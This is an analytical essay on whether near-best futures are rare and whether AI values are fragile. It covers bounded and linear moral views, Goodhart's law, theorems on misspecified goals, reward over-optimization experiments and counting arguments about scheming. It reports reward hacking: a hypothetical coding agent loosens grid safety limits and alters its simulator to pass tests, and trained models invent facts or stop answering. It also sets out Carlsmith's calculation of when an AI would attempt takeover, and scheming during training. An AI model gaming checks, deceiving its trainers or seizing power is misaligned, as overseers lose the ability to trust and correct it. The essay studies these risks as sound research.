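A civilization that fills the galaxies also has to put their resources to the right use. If the best use of a star's energy produces 100 units of value and a decent use produces 5, a universe of decent uses is worth 5% as much as a universe of the best uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is probably large. They quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who each claimed he would give up years of life for ecstasies he described, though Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey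 in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is weak, because people's reports of their own most intense experiences reveal very little about how much value different civilizations could get out of a star.

A stronger consideration is that there are astronomically many ways to arrange matter, and it would be surprising if many of them were nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even someone unsure whether the best use of resources is far better than a typical one should act as if it is, because the cases with a huge gap dominate the average. That is right about expected value, but we can't infer from it how likely a mostly-great future is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the best use is 10 times as good as a typical one and a 50% chance that it is only 1.2 times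 as good. On average the best use is 5.6 times as good, so a typical use gets 18% of the expected maximum. Still, there is a 50% chance that a typical use gets 83% of the true maximum.

A well-known objection to linear views is that they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people find this absurd, which is a reason to look for views on which value has an upper limit.

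### Views on which value has a limit

The limit might apply to the universe as a whole, so that extra happy lives add less and less as the total approaches some maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that in practice such views are just as fussy as linear views, even though they sound easygoing. The universe is probably enormous, perhaps infinite, and very likely contains many other civilizations, so whatever humanity does would change the total by a tiny proportion. Over such a small range, a curve is almost a straight line. For example, a billionaire who finds two dollars gains almost exactly twice as much as one who finds a single dollar, even though money matters less to her the more she has. The argument would fail if humanity turned out to be alone.

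The limit might instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Civilization could then approach the limit using a small part of the available resources. Whether the view is easygoing depends on how it combines good things with bad things.

To see why, let one unit of good be the amount in common-sense utopia and one unit of bad be an equally large amount of suffering. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which always stays below 1. Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, just enough to count as mostly great. A view that counts goods and bads separately applies the formula to each and subtracts the result for the bads from the result for the goods. A view that counts them jointly applies the formula to the goods minus the bads.

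Suppose one future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. Counting good and bad separately gives the mixed future a value of 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the pure one 5/6, or about 0.83. Counting them jointly gives the mixed future 9/10, which is higher than the pure future's 5/6.

Suppose civilization spreads to all 10²² stars that Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could reach, and one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something as bad as common-sense utopia is good. If goods and bads are counted separately, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so the future falls just short of being mostly great. If the world had $400 trillion of wealth, that share would be about four millionths of a cent. A view on which such a small flaw matters this much is clearly fussy. It is even fussier if bad things weigh more heavily than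 good ones, or if there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

But much of this intolerance comes from the size of the civilization. Under the same formula, a civilization of ten utopian star systems in which bads amount to 1% of goods is worth about 0.82, while one of a hundred systems with the same proportion of bads is worth 0.49. On this view, a modest civilization with ordinary flaws could easily be mostly great, and the danger lies in expanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill can call the view fussy because they expect humanity's descendants to settle many other stars.

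### The easygoing view and its price

If the value humanity can add has a low limit, and goods and bads are counted jointly, a vast civilization can waste most of its resources, contain a great deal of suffering and still come close to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably easygoing, but they object to it on several other grounds.

One problem is that the view can prefer a gamble that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose a coin toss has already settled whether distant aliens produced 0 or 10 units of value. Humanity can add 5 units in either case, or it can add 16 if the aliens produced 0 and nothing if they produced 10. The first plan leaves the universe with 5 or 15 units, and the second leaves it with 16 or 10, so the second has both a better worst case and a better best case. But when the formula x/(1 + x) is applied only to humanity's contribution,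 the first plan scores 0.83 and the second averages 0.47. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance. It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks we should care about how good the universe is rather than how much of that good we produced.

Another objection is that the joint view has tipping points, where a small addition makes an implausibly large difference. Suppose that a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, so that the future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then make the future mostly great.

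The joint view also has trouble with very bad futures. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small risk of disaster outweighs a near-certainty of paradise. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst future −10,000. A 99.98% chance of the best and a 0.02% chance of the worst has an expected value of about −1, which is worse than extinction. But if there is a limit, a world that is already terrible can hardly get worse, so it would be acceptable to risk unlimited further torture for a modest chance of improvement.

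These are good reasons to doubt the easygoing view, but not to think it unusually bad, because every view on the list has implications that most people would reject. Linear views imply that we should prefer tiny chances of enormous futures, and separate counting makes a nearly perfect galactic civilization worth less than a small one.

MacAskill has since developed another kind of bounded view with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he presents it as a candidate for the theory of population ethics that Derek Parfit had been looking for. He explains in a follow-up that each further near-duplicate of a life or experience adds less value, and that the total value of such duplicates approaches a limit. On this view, Yudkowsky is largely right about the mind without boredom, because its billionth replay of the same experience adds almost nothing.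 A future might need great variety to be very good, but it wouldn't need a huge population. MacAskill does not claim that anyone should believe the view outright, and in *The Saturation View* he calls some of its implications about very bad worlds "hard to stomach".

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a problem with how views on which value saturates treat suffering. If the badness of suffering also levels off, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion. If it doesn't, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision.

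### Views that do not give numbers

All of this assumes that a moral view can put every future on one scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a very substantive assumption and accept that reasonable people may reject it. For example, a person might think that a civilization of contemplative monks and one of explorers are both splendid, and that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal either. If they were exactly equal, making the monks slightly happier would make their civilization better than the explorers', and she may deny that it would. She might also think that a chance of the best feasible future is worse than the certainty of the monks' future if that chance is below 20%, and better if it is above 80%, with no fact of the matter in between. The monks' future would then be neither clearly mostly great nor clearly not mostly great.

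Cosmos Institute objects to scoring futures by formula. It holds that people learn what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, so a theorist today can't know how to score lives that nobody has tried. This is a good reason to distrust precise rankings of distant futures, but not to reject all comparisons. The institute itself accepts that some futures are much better than others.

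Even where the numbers make sense, readers can misread a low one. Moorhouse warned in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren, although its joy, freedom and discovery would all be real. On a linear view, if the best feasible future would put one common-sense utopia around each of 10²² stars, then a hundred-thousandth of that is 10¹⁷ such utopias, with 10²⁸ wonderfully happy people alive at any time. So "No Easy Eutopia" supports the claim that most futures fall far short of what is possible, but it gives much less support to Yudkowsky's claim that they would contain almost nothing of worth.

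One commenter in the thread accepted that the target is narrow but doubted that we should aim for it. He argued that if we will probably miss it, we should work on reliably improving society as it is now. Moorhouse replied that the argument for a narrow target does not require anyone to stake everything on a slim chance of eutopia, and that he hopes the two approaches mostly lead to the same actions, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. He may be right about that example, but the approaches conflict when reaching the best future would require a period of great danger.

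### When we are unsure which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these views, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how to average across them. They imagine someone who gives equal credence to three versions of utilitarianism: one where value has no limits, one where it has an upper and a lower limit, and one where it has an upper limit but suffering can keep making things worse. The best feasible future is worth 1 on all three. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on the other two, which averages to about 0.53, so it counts as mostly great.

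That result depends on assuming that the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and the choice of scale can reverse a decision. For example, suppose a safer option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction, while a riskier option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. For simplicity, the table treats eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Dystopia is worth −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third.

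| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Upper and lower limit | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average, if the best future matters equally on all three | 0.53 | −333 |
| Average, if the worst future matters equally on the first and third | 167 | 1,667 |

The last row follows Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion that the first and third views agree about how bad suffering is. If so, the worst future should be worth −10,000 on both. On the unlimited view, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so the best future becomes worth 10,000 and this view outweighs the others. The riskier option goes from far worse than extinction to ten times as good as the safer one.

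Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the scale in the fourth row because it depends on the size of the universe. About a century ago, astronomers discovered that the universe within reach is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On that scale, the discovery should have made people give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight when comparing outcomes of a fixed size, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unlimited view more influence. That view is fussy, so the combined verdict tends to be fussy too. But one method they find plausible, which equalizes how widely values vary on each view, makes the two options almost equally good, with the safer one slightly ahead. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusions from them.

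### Futures run by humans

The argument for fussy views applies whether humans or AIs are in charge. The people in common-sense utopia, the future owners of digital minds and the voters who might choose the wrong population size are all human. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) thinks humanity has more than an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI this century. He expects that even if humanity avoids them, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

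MacAskill compares two ways of helping, using his own rough estimates that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future, if it does, would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing the 20% risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much, though he thinks this is probably harder than surviving. Anyone who accepts these estimates also accepts that futures under human control, too, usually lose most of the possible value.

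Humanity's survival is therefore not enough for a near-best future, and human control may not be necessary either. According to a footnote in the essay, a society run by AIs could reach such a future if the AIs came to hold the right moral view and cared about acting on it. "No Easy Eutopia" gives no reason to think that AIs would be more or less likely than humans to do so. When MacAskill sets up the series, he treats a takeover by misaligned AI as a future of roughly zero value. That claim needs its own argument, because the rarity of near-best futures counts equally against a human civilization that isn't aiming for one.

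## Why strong optimization can turn a small difference in values into a large loss

If near-best futures are rare, even an AI with almost the right values might not get close to one, because an agent that optimizes hard for a goal tends to use up whatever the goal leaves out (premise 3). Similarly, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may stop teaching anything that isn't tested.

### Measures that fail at the extremes

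Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways this can happen. Extremal Goodhart matters most for value fragility. Worlds in which a measure takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary worlds in which people saw it track their goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this as selection that pushes the world into a region where old relationships no longer hold. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 meters tall and needed leg braces to walk.

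Garrabrant contrasts this with a milder effect, regressional Goodhart. A random seven-foot man is probably worse at basketball than the best player, who may be much shorter, because choosing people by height also selects for factors unrelated to skill. But someone who knows only the candidates' heights should still choose the tallest. With regressional Goodhart, the option that scores highest is worse than its score suggests but is still the best choice, whereas with extremal Goodhart it may be worse than an option with a moderate score.

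One of Garrabrant's examples shows how further optimization can undo earlier gains. Points are scattered over a disc, and each point's horizontal position is its score on the measure, while its vertical position is its true value. Most points lie near a diagonal, so points further right tend to be higher. If we sample ten points and pick the one furthest right, it will probably be fairly high. Somewhat larger samples tend to give even higher picks. But with a big enough sample, the point we pick lies near the rightmost edge of the disc, which is only halfway up. Nearly all the gain in true value is then lost, although the result is average rather than terrible.

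A difference in values can cause a large loss only if it is large for at least some outcomes. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1, and the AI's score for every possible outcome is within 0.05 of the true value. At worst, the AI overrates the outcome it chooses by 0.05 and underrates the best one by 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the AI judges everything correctly except the crash, which it misjudges completely. The risk therefore depends on whether values that look right in familiar cases stay right in the unfamiliar ones that a powerful agent can bring about.

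### What happens to the things a goal omits

Under extremal Goodhart, a measure might fail, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions it must. In the paper's model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but she gives a robot a goal that includes only J of them, where J < L. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot keeps raising its score until it approaches the maximum, and nothing apart from that score connects the robot's behavior to what the human wants.

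If such a robot settles on a final state, it will have reduced every attribute that its goal omits to the minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. But the main theorem shows that, under two further conditions, the robot eventually pushes the human's utility below any level we name. The first is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u to the human is compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

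The proof starts with all the feasible states that reach a given level of utility. One of these gives the robot the highest score in the set. From that state, the robot could still raise its score by slightly reducing an attribute omitted from its goal to increase one that the goal includes. Its highest possible score therefore lies outside the set, and a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually leave the set.

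Relaxing the assumptions one at a time shows how much the theorem depends on each.

- **Shared resources.** If the omitted attributes don't compete with the others, the robot has no reason to reduce them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that has to keep the omitted attributes constant. With a suitable goal, everything it gains is then a gain for the human.
- **Compactness.** If more of one good can always make up for less of another at a fixed rate, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute forever without making the human worse off.
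- **A low minimum.** If an omitted attribute can't fall very far, the loss is limited.
- **A fixed goal.** If the human can keep revising the goal, and the robot changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources, she can steer it toward steady improvement. Combining this with the requirement to leave other attributes alone leads to the best possible state.

The last of these fits Grace's point that mistakes matter less when people can correct them. But it assumes that the robot lets the human change its goal, and an AI that had already taken control might not allow that.

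The paper's illustration shows a less extreme loss than its theorem. A recommendation system affects ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises total value at first, then lowers it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that users end up worse off than they started. But the system finishes with about 7.1 of revenue, 7.1 of engagement and none of the other two. That is still 71% of the best total, so omitting half of what matters causes a substantial loss here but doesn't make the result nearly worthless.

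### Splitting a budget between two goods

As a simpler example, suppose a budget of 100 has to cover two goods, x and y, and the true value of the result is the square root of x times y. Neither good is worth anything without the other. The best split, 50 of each, has a value of 50. The table shows how much value results when agents with other goals control the budget, and how much would result if true value were x + y instead.

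| What the agent does | x | y | Value if it is √(xy) | Value if it is x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the budget equally | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weights the goods 90:10 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Weights the goods 99:1 | 99 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Wants only x | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Takes 40 for a third good, z, and leaves the rest to people who split it well | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Wants unlimited z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

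Leaving out a good is much worse than giving it too little weight. An agent that ignores y loses all the value, but one that gives y a tenth of the budget keeps 60% of it. Small errors in the weights make little difference. A 60:40 split is worth 49, which is 98% of the maximum.

That result depends on the agent recognizing that it needs some of both goods. Suppose instead that it treats them as substitutes and maximizes 0.51x + 0.49y. The weights are almost equal, but a unit of x scores slightly higher than a unit of y, so the agent spends everything on x and the true value is 0. Misunderstanding how goods combine can therefore lose more value than misjudging their importance.

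If the goods are substitutes, as in the last column, ignoring one of them loses no value. A hedonist might see two sources of equal pleasure as substitutes. The loss also depends on how low the neglected good can go. If something guarantees at least 20 units of y, the agent that wants only x leaves 80 units of x and 20 of y, which is worth 40.

An agent that wants something worthless can still leave a good future if it wants only a limited amount of it. Taking 40 from a budget of 10,000 for z would reduce the value by less than half a percent, provided the agent left the rest alone.

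### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about her preferences to make it safe. The agent knows how the world works and picks the plan that leads to the highest-scoring outcomes. They compare it with an agent that acts at random, and in their model the danger comes from competence. A robot that moves its joints at random falls over and is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal might rearrange the whole world.

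One example is a coding agent that runs software for a power grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem shows that a safe goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer. Suppose the designer needs an average value of at least 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary goal would typically produce about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is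 large but achievable. They expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing just one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value but still treats the groups as independent. Human values are more connected than that, since someone who learns that torture is wrong in Paris can infer that it is wrong in Rome. Machine learning works by finding such patterns, and Grace and the pessimists mainly disagree about how far AIs would extend them correctly. The theorem shows how much a designer would have to specify if AIs didn't generalize beyond these groups.

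Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be useful even when the designer gives very little information. With any information at all, there is some goal that, if pursued weakly enough, does better on average than acting without information, as long as some of the ordinary plans available to the agent are better than others. So in their model, a strong optimizer can ruin the world by pursuing a goal that would have made a weak optimizer helpful.

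### Two agents with slightly different values

Yudkowsky's claim compares an AI's values with human ones. Carlsmith states the problem for any two agents, A and B, whose values on reflection (those they would endorse after careful and well-informed thought) differ slightly. He calls value fragile if we should expect a future that A optimizes intensely to be worth little by B's standards.

Carlsmith separates value fragility from the claim that reflection leads different agents to different values. Two people might disagree now but agree after long thought, so that neither has anything to fear from the other's ideal future. Value could still be fragile if an agent that ended up with slightly different values would create a future that both of them found worthless. Or they might never fully agree, but each might think the other's ideal future was excellent. If reflection leads agents to different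 values and value is fragile, the problem arises between humans as well as between humans and AIs.

The definition has clear exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied with the future a paperclip maximizer creates, though the maximizer would be very unhappy if the other agent got its way. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer. Carlsmith takes extremal Goodhart to imply that B should value A's ideal universe about as highly as a random one, and a random universe might contain little suffering. Fragility also fails if A cares somewhat about how things go by B's standards. Even a small concern could get B most of what it wants if B's wants are modest.

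Carlsmith thinks the case for fragility probably requires extreme optimization, but he leaves open how extreme. The example of a paperclip maker can mislead us because its goal is very different from human values, so even a halfhearted one produces little that humans value. Suppose instead that an AI tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what these words mean. In ordinary situations it will usually do the same things as an AI with the right ideas. It needs a wide range of options to find the unusual cases in which the two differ a lot.

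He also argues that fragility could affect whether an AI tries to take power. Suppose an AI gives its own ideal future a value of 1, a failed takeover 0 and a future run by humans v. If it has no scruples about the means, it should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is higher than v. If value is fragile and v is 0.05, even a 10% chance is enough, whereas a v of 0.95 would require a chance above 95%. When success is nearly certain, fragility hardly matters, because even an AI that liked the human future almost as much as its own would gain something by taking over. Carlsmith therefore suggests that humans could make takeover less attractive by credibly committing to share power with AIs, which would raise v.

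### Agents that do not maximize

The standard argument treats a powerful AI as an agent that maximizes a score. Carlsmith thinks this is a substantial assumption. An AI might care about its own conduct as well as outcomes, like a person who refuses to lie even when lying would help. It might care only about the near future, or get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources.

Even if most of an AI's desires are modest, a single desire that always calls for more resources is enough to determine what happens to distant galaxies, as with Dai's alien. But an AI that needs the galaxies only for the last 1% of its satisfaction might be willing to trade them away for security.

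Researchers have also looked for ways to build agents that optimize less strongly. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing options that score well but are not so extreme that the measure stops working, and mentions a method called quantilization. An agent using it might consider the actions a human could plausibly take, find the top 1% by its own score, and pick one at random. If one plausible human action in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% can be. A maximizer offers no such protection, because the action with the highest score could be the disastrous one. But an agent that makes 10,000 independent choices by quantilization could still expect one disaster. The method also gives up many of the new ideas that make a superintelligence useful, since the agent chooses only among things people might have done anyway.

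### Many AIs instead of one

Carlsmith shares some of the common intuition that a future with many powerful AIs is safer than one with a single ruler, but has not found a strong argument for it. If the AIs divide the universe and each maximizes its own goal, we may get a galaxy of paperclips next to a galaxy of staples. If they bargain, they may end up acting like one agent with a mixture of their goals, which will still leave out anything that none of them wants.

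The two-good example suggests that AIs with narrow goals can complement each other, so having many AIs can help, but only under certain conditions. Suppose ten AIs each receive 10 units of the budget. One wants only x, one wants only y, and the other eight want worthless things. Together they produce 10 units of x and 10 of y, which is worth 10, or a fifth of the best possible value. If any one of them had controlled the whole budget, the value would have been 0.

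However, the formula counts x and y even when they are in different places. If x is comfort and y is freedom, it counts comfortable prisoners on one planet and miserable free people on another, even though nobody has both. Yudkowsky could make the same reply about consciousness and discovery, because a scientist who feels nothing gains nothing from a machine in another galaxy that feels pleasure but discovers nothing.

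Having many AIs also makes it more likely that at least one of them has the right values. If exactly one of the ten does, it will split its 10 units well and produce a value of 5. If a single AI picked at random from the ten took everything, there would be a 10% chance of a value of 50, which also averages 5. Dividing power therefore removes the risk of getting nothing without changing the average. On moral views where value levels off as resources grow, dividing power also raises the average, because the first tenth of the resources does more good than any later tenth. But as Carlsmith points out, having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will have exactly the right values.

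He also considers whether rivals might hold each other back from extreme optimization, but can't think of a convincing example. Rivals might equally push each other to use every available resource to compete.

### Tests of over-optimization in trained models

We can observe a small-scale version of the problem in language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, so that it predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To measure the effect on true quality, researchers can use a larger "gold" reward model in place of people and train a smaller proxy reward model on its scores. They then optimize answers for the proxy's score and track the gold score.

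Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in 2023. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that the gold score first rose with the square root of the distance between the trained model and the original, then fell. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality declines similarly under methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

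This rise and fall is not inevitable. If a proxy scores every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and optimizing for it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that the outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the behavior that optimization encourages. It also cites theoretical work from 2025 that identifies conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

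Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of feedback affects the best gold score a model can reach. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. According to the theory behind the experiment, 500 times as much data increases the achievable gain by only about 40%. More feedback therefore lets us optimize further before the gold score starts to fall, but the returns diminish quickly.

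Aouad and colleagues also analyze a proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward, based on the feedback so far. If the feedback gives no information about an answer, the proxy scores it as average, not very high. They prove that the policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimizing harder can't reduce it. On this model, the damage comes from overconfidence about unfamiliar options. An AI that was properly uncertain about human values, and wanted to satisfy them, might avoid much of it. But the proof also assumes that the proxy uses an accurate prior for how rewards vary, which is much easier to ensure in a mathematical model than in the real world.

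In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to score well on proxy reward models from the same two families. They measured true quality with a gold score from two larger reward models. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. Yet the gold score leveled off and fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a standard penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. The fall was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. An AI that had taken over the world would face no such penalty, so the result is better evidence that limiting optimization helps than evidence of what happens without limits.

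The models also learned different bad habits from different proxies. The proxies couldn't check facts. The Llama proxy rewarded signs of diligence, and training against it raised the share of simple factual questions the two models left unanswered from 10% and 21% to 67% and 98%. They usually explained how to look the answer up instead. Models trained against the Qwen proxy, which rewarded confident detail, kept answering. They invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training.

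Other recent experiments found sharper declines. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained to reason about legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that when a proxy learned only from numerical scores, over-optimization appeared within 200 steps in every round of training, even though the researchers kept updating the proxy. A proxy that also learned from written feedback was more resistant to over-optimization.

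These experiments support the claim that optimizing for an imperfect goal often stops helping and sometimes does harm. They are weaker evidence that the harm would be nearly total in a future run by AI. The models chose among answers to ordinary prompts, and in the experiments with a gold score, "true quality" was a score produced by another model. Nobody has tested what happens when an agent with almost the right values can reshape the world.

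Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the reward during training, by replacing the proxy score with the gold score on randomly chosen answers and penalizing the model for unearned reward. When they checked 20% of answers, the final model beat its earlier version in 71% of comparisons, up from 67% without checks. Checking 2% of answers with penalties ten times as large made almost no difference. Frequent small corrections worked better than rare severe ones, which is roughly what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts, as long as someone can still make the corrections.

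## What values would AIs that humans build have?

Experiments on over-optimization show how a model responds to a flawed score that researchers chose, but not what a trained AI would itself try to bring about if it were in charge. Premise 4 is that such an AI's goals would probably leave out something essential. Whether that is true depends on how training selects goals, and it doesn't follow from the fact that most possible goals are worthless. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet almost every book in a library makes sense, because writers don't pick letters at random.

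### Counting possible goals

In a counting argument, we infer that something is likely because there are many ways for it to happen. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes one about human survival. The premises are that an AI could end up with any of a vast number of possible goals, and that only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. So unless training selects strongly for those goals, the AI will probably have a different one. If we replace "our survival" with "a valuable future", we get a short argument for premise 4.

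Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Suppose people train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, but it might instead like smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from its owner. They think it would most likely end up with many such preferences at once. All of these preferences lead to a red barn during training, but they could lead to very different futures if the AI became much smarter.

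Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that this kind of reasoning would also prove that machine learning never works. One of their examples is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible questions. A function that answers those 992 correctly can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so almost every function that fits the training data gets nearly all the other questions wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail on new questions, but such networks do learn to add.

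The bad networks exist, and training could in principle find them. Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that classify their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Many of these are very similar internally to the networks that ordinary training finds. Yet in one demonstration, ordinary training avoided them all and produced a network that classified about 98.5% of new examples correctly. We can therefore infer very little from the number of bad networks about how often training will produce one.

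The argument doesn't specify how a goal is picked at random, and Bertrand's paradox shows why this matters. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. Phrases like "a random chord" and "a random goal" have no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure for picking one.

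Premise 4 therefore needs a probability distribution over the AIs that developers might train. Suppose only one of a million possible goals is good. If training produces that goal half the time, the chance of a good goal is 50%, not one in a million.

Some defenders of counting arguments accept this and give more weight to simpler goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity are then equivalent. For example, if a random string of bits determines an AI's goal, and being helpful requires 20 of those bits to have particular values, only about one string in a million will make the AI helpful. Weighting by simplicity also explains why networks learn to add, since the rule for addition is much shorter than a list of millions of arbitrary answers. So it avoids Belrose and Pope's objection while still predicting bad goals.

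But training can correct a wrong rule for addition, because someone who learns one will soon get one of the 992 training questions wrong. The commenter thinks training can't correct bad goals in the same way, because an AI with almost any goal might behave well during training if it realizes that this will help it get what it wants later. Researchers call this scheming. The commenter accepts that scheming may not be a good description of current language models, and that if it is not a realistic possibility, counting provides negligible evidence for doom.

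Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Their estimate seems much too confident about systems that nobody had built when they wrote. Their objection removes one reason to expect scheming but doesn't provide strong evidence that scheming won't happen.

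When an AI isn't scheming, a small change to its training can make a large difference to its goal. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the AI learned a wrong goal that fit the data, but the fix was easy once someone had thought of the right test.

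*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* notes that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. Yet smart animals often have legs, because natural selection favored legs. We don't know how hard it is to design a training process that favors good values as reliably. A counting argument gives us some reason to worry if we know nothing else about how an AI came about, but we know quite a lot about how developers train language models.

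### Learning from human writing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. To do this well, the model has to represent what people want, fear and condemn, because these things affect what they write. Developers then train it to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

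In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that training can attach a model's motives to concepts such as honesty because the model already has those concepts when developers start to shape its behavior. Natural selection could not attach early humans' motives to genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. The gap between what evolution selected for and what people want is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

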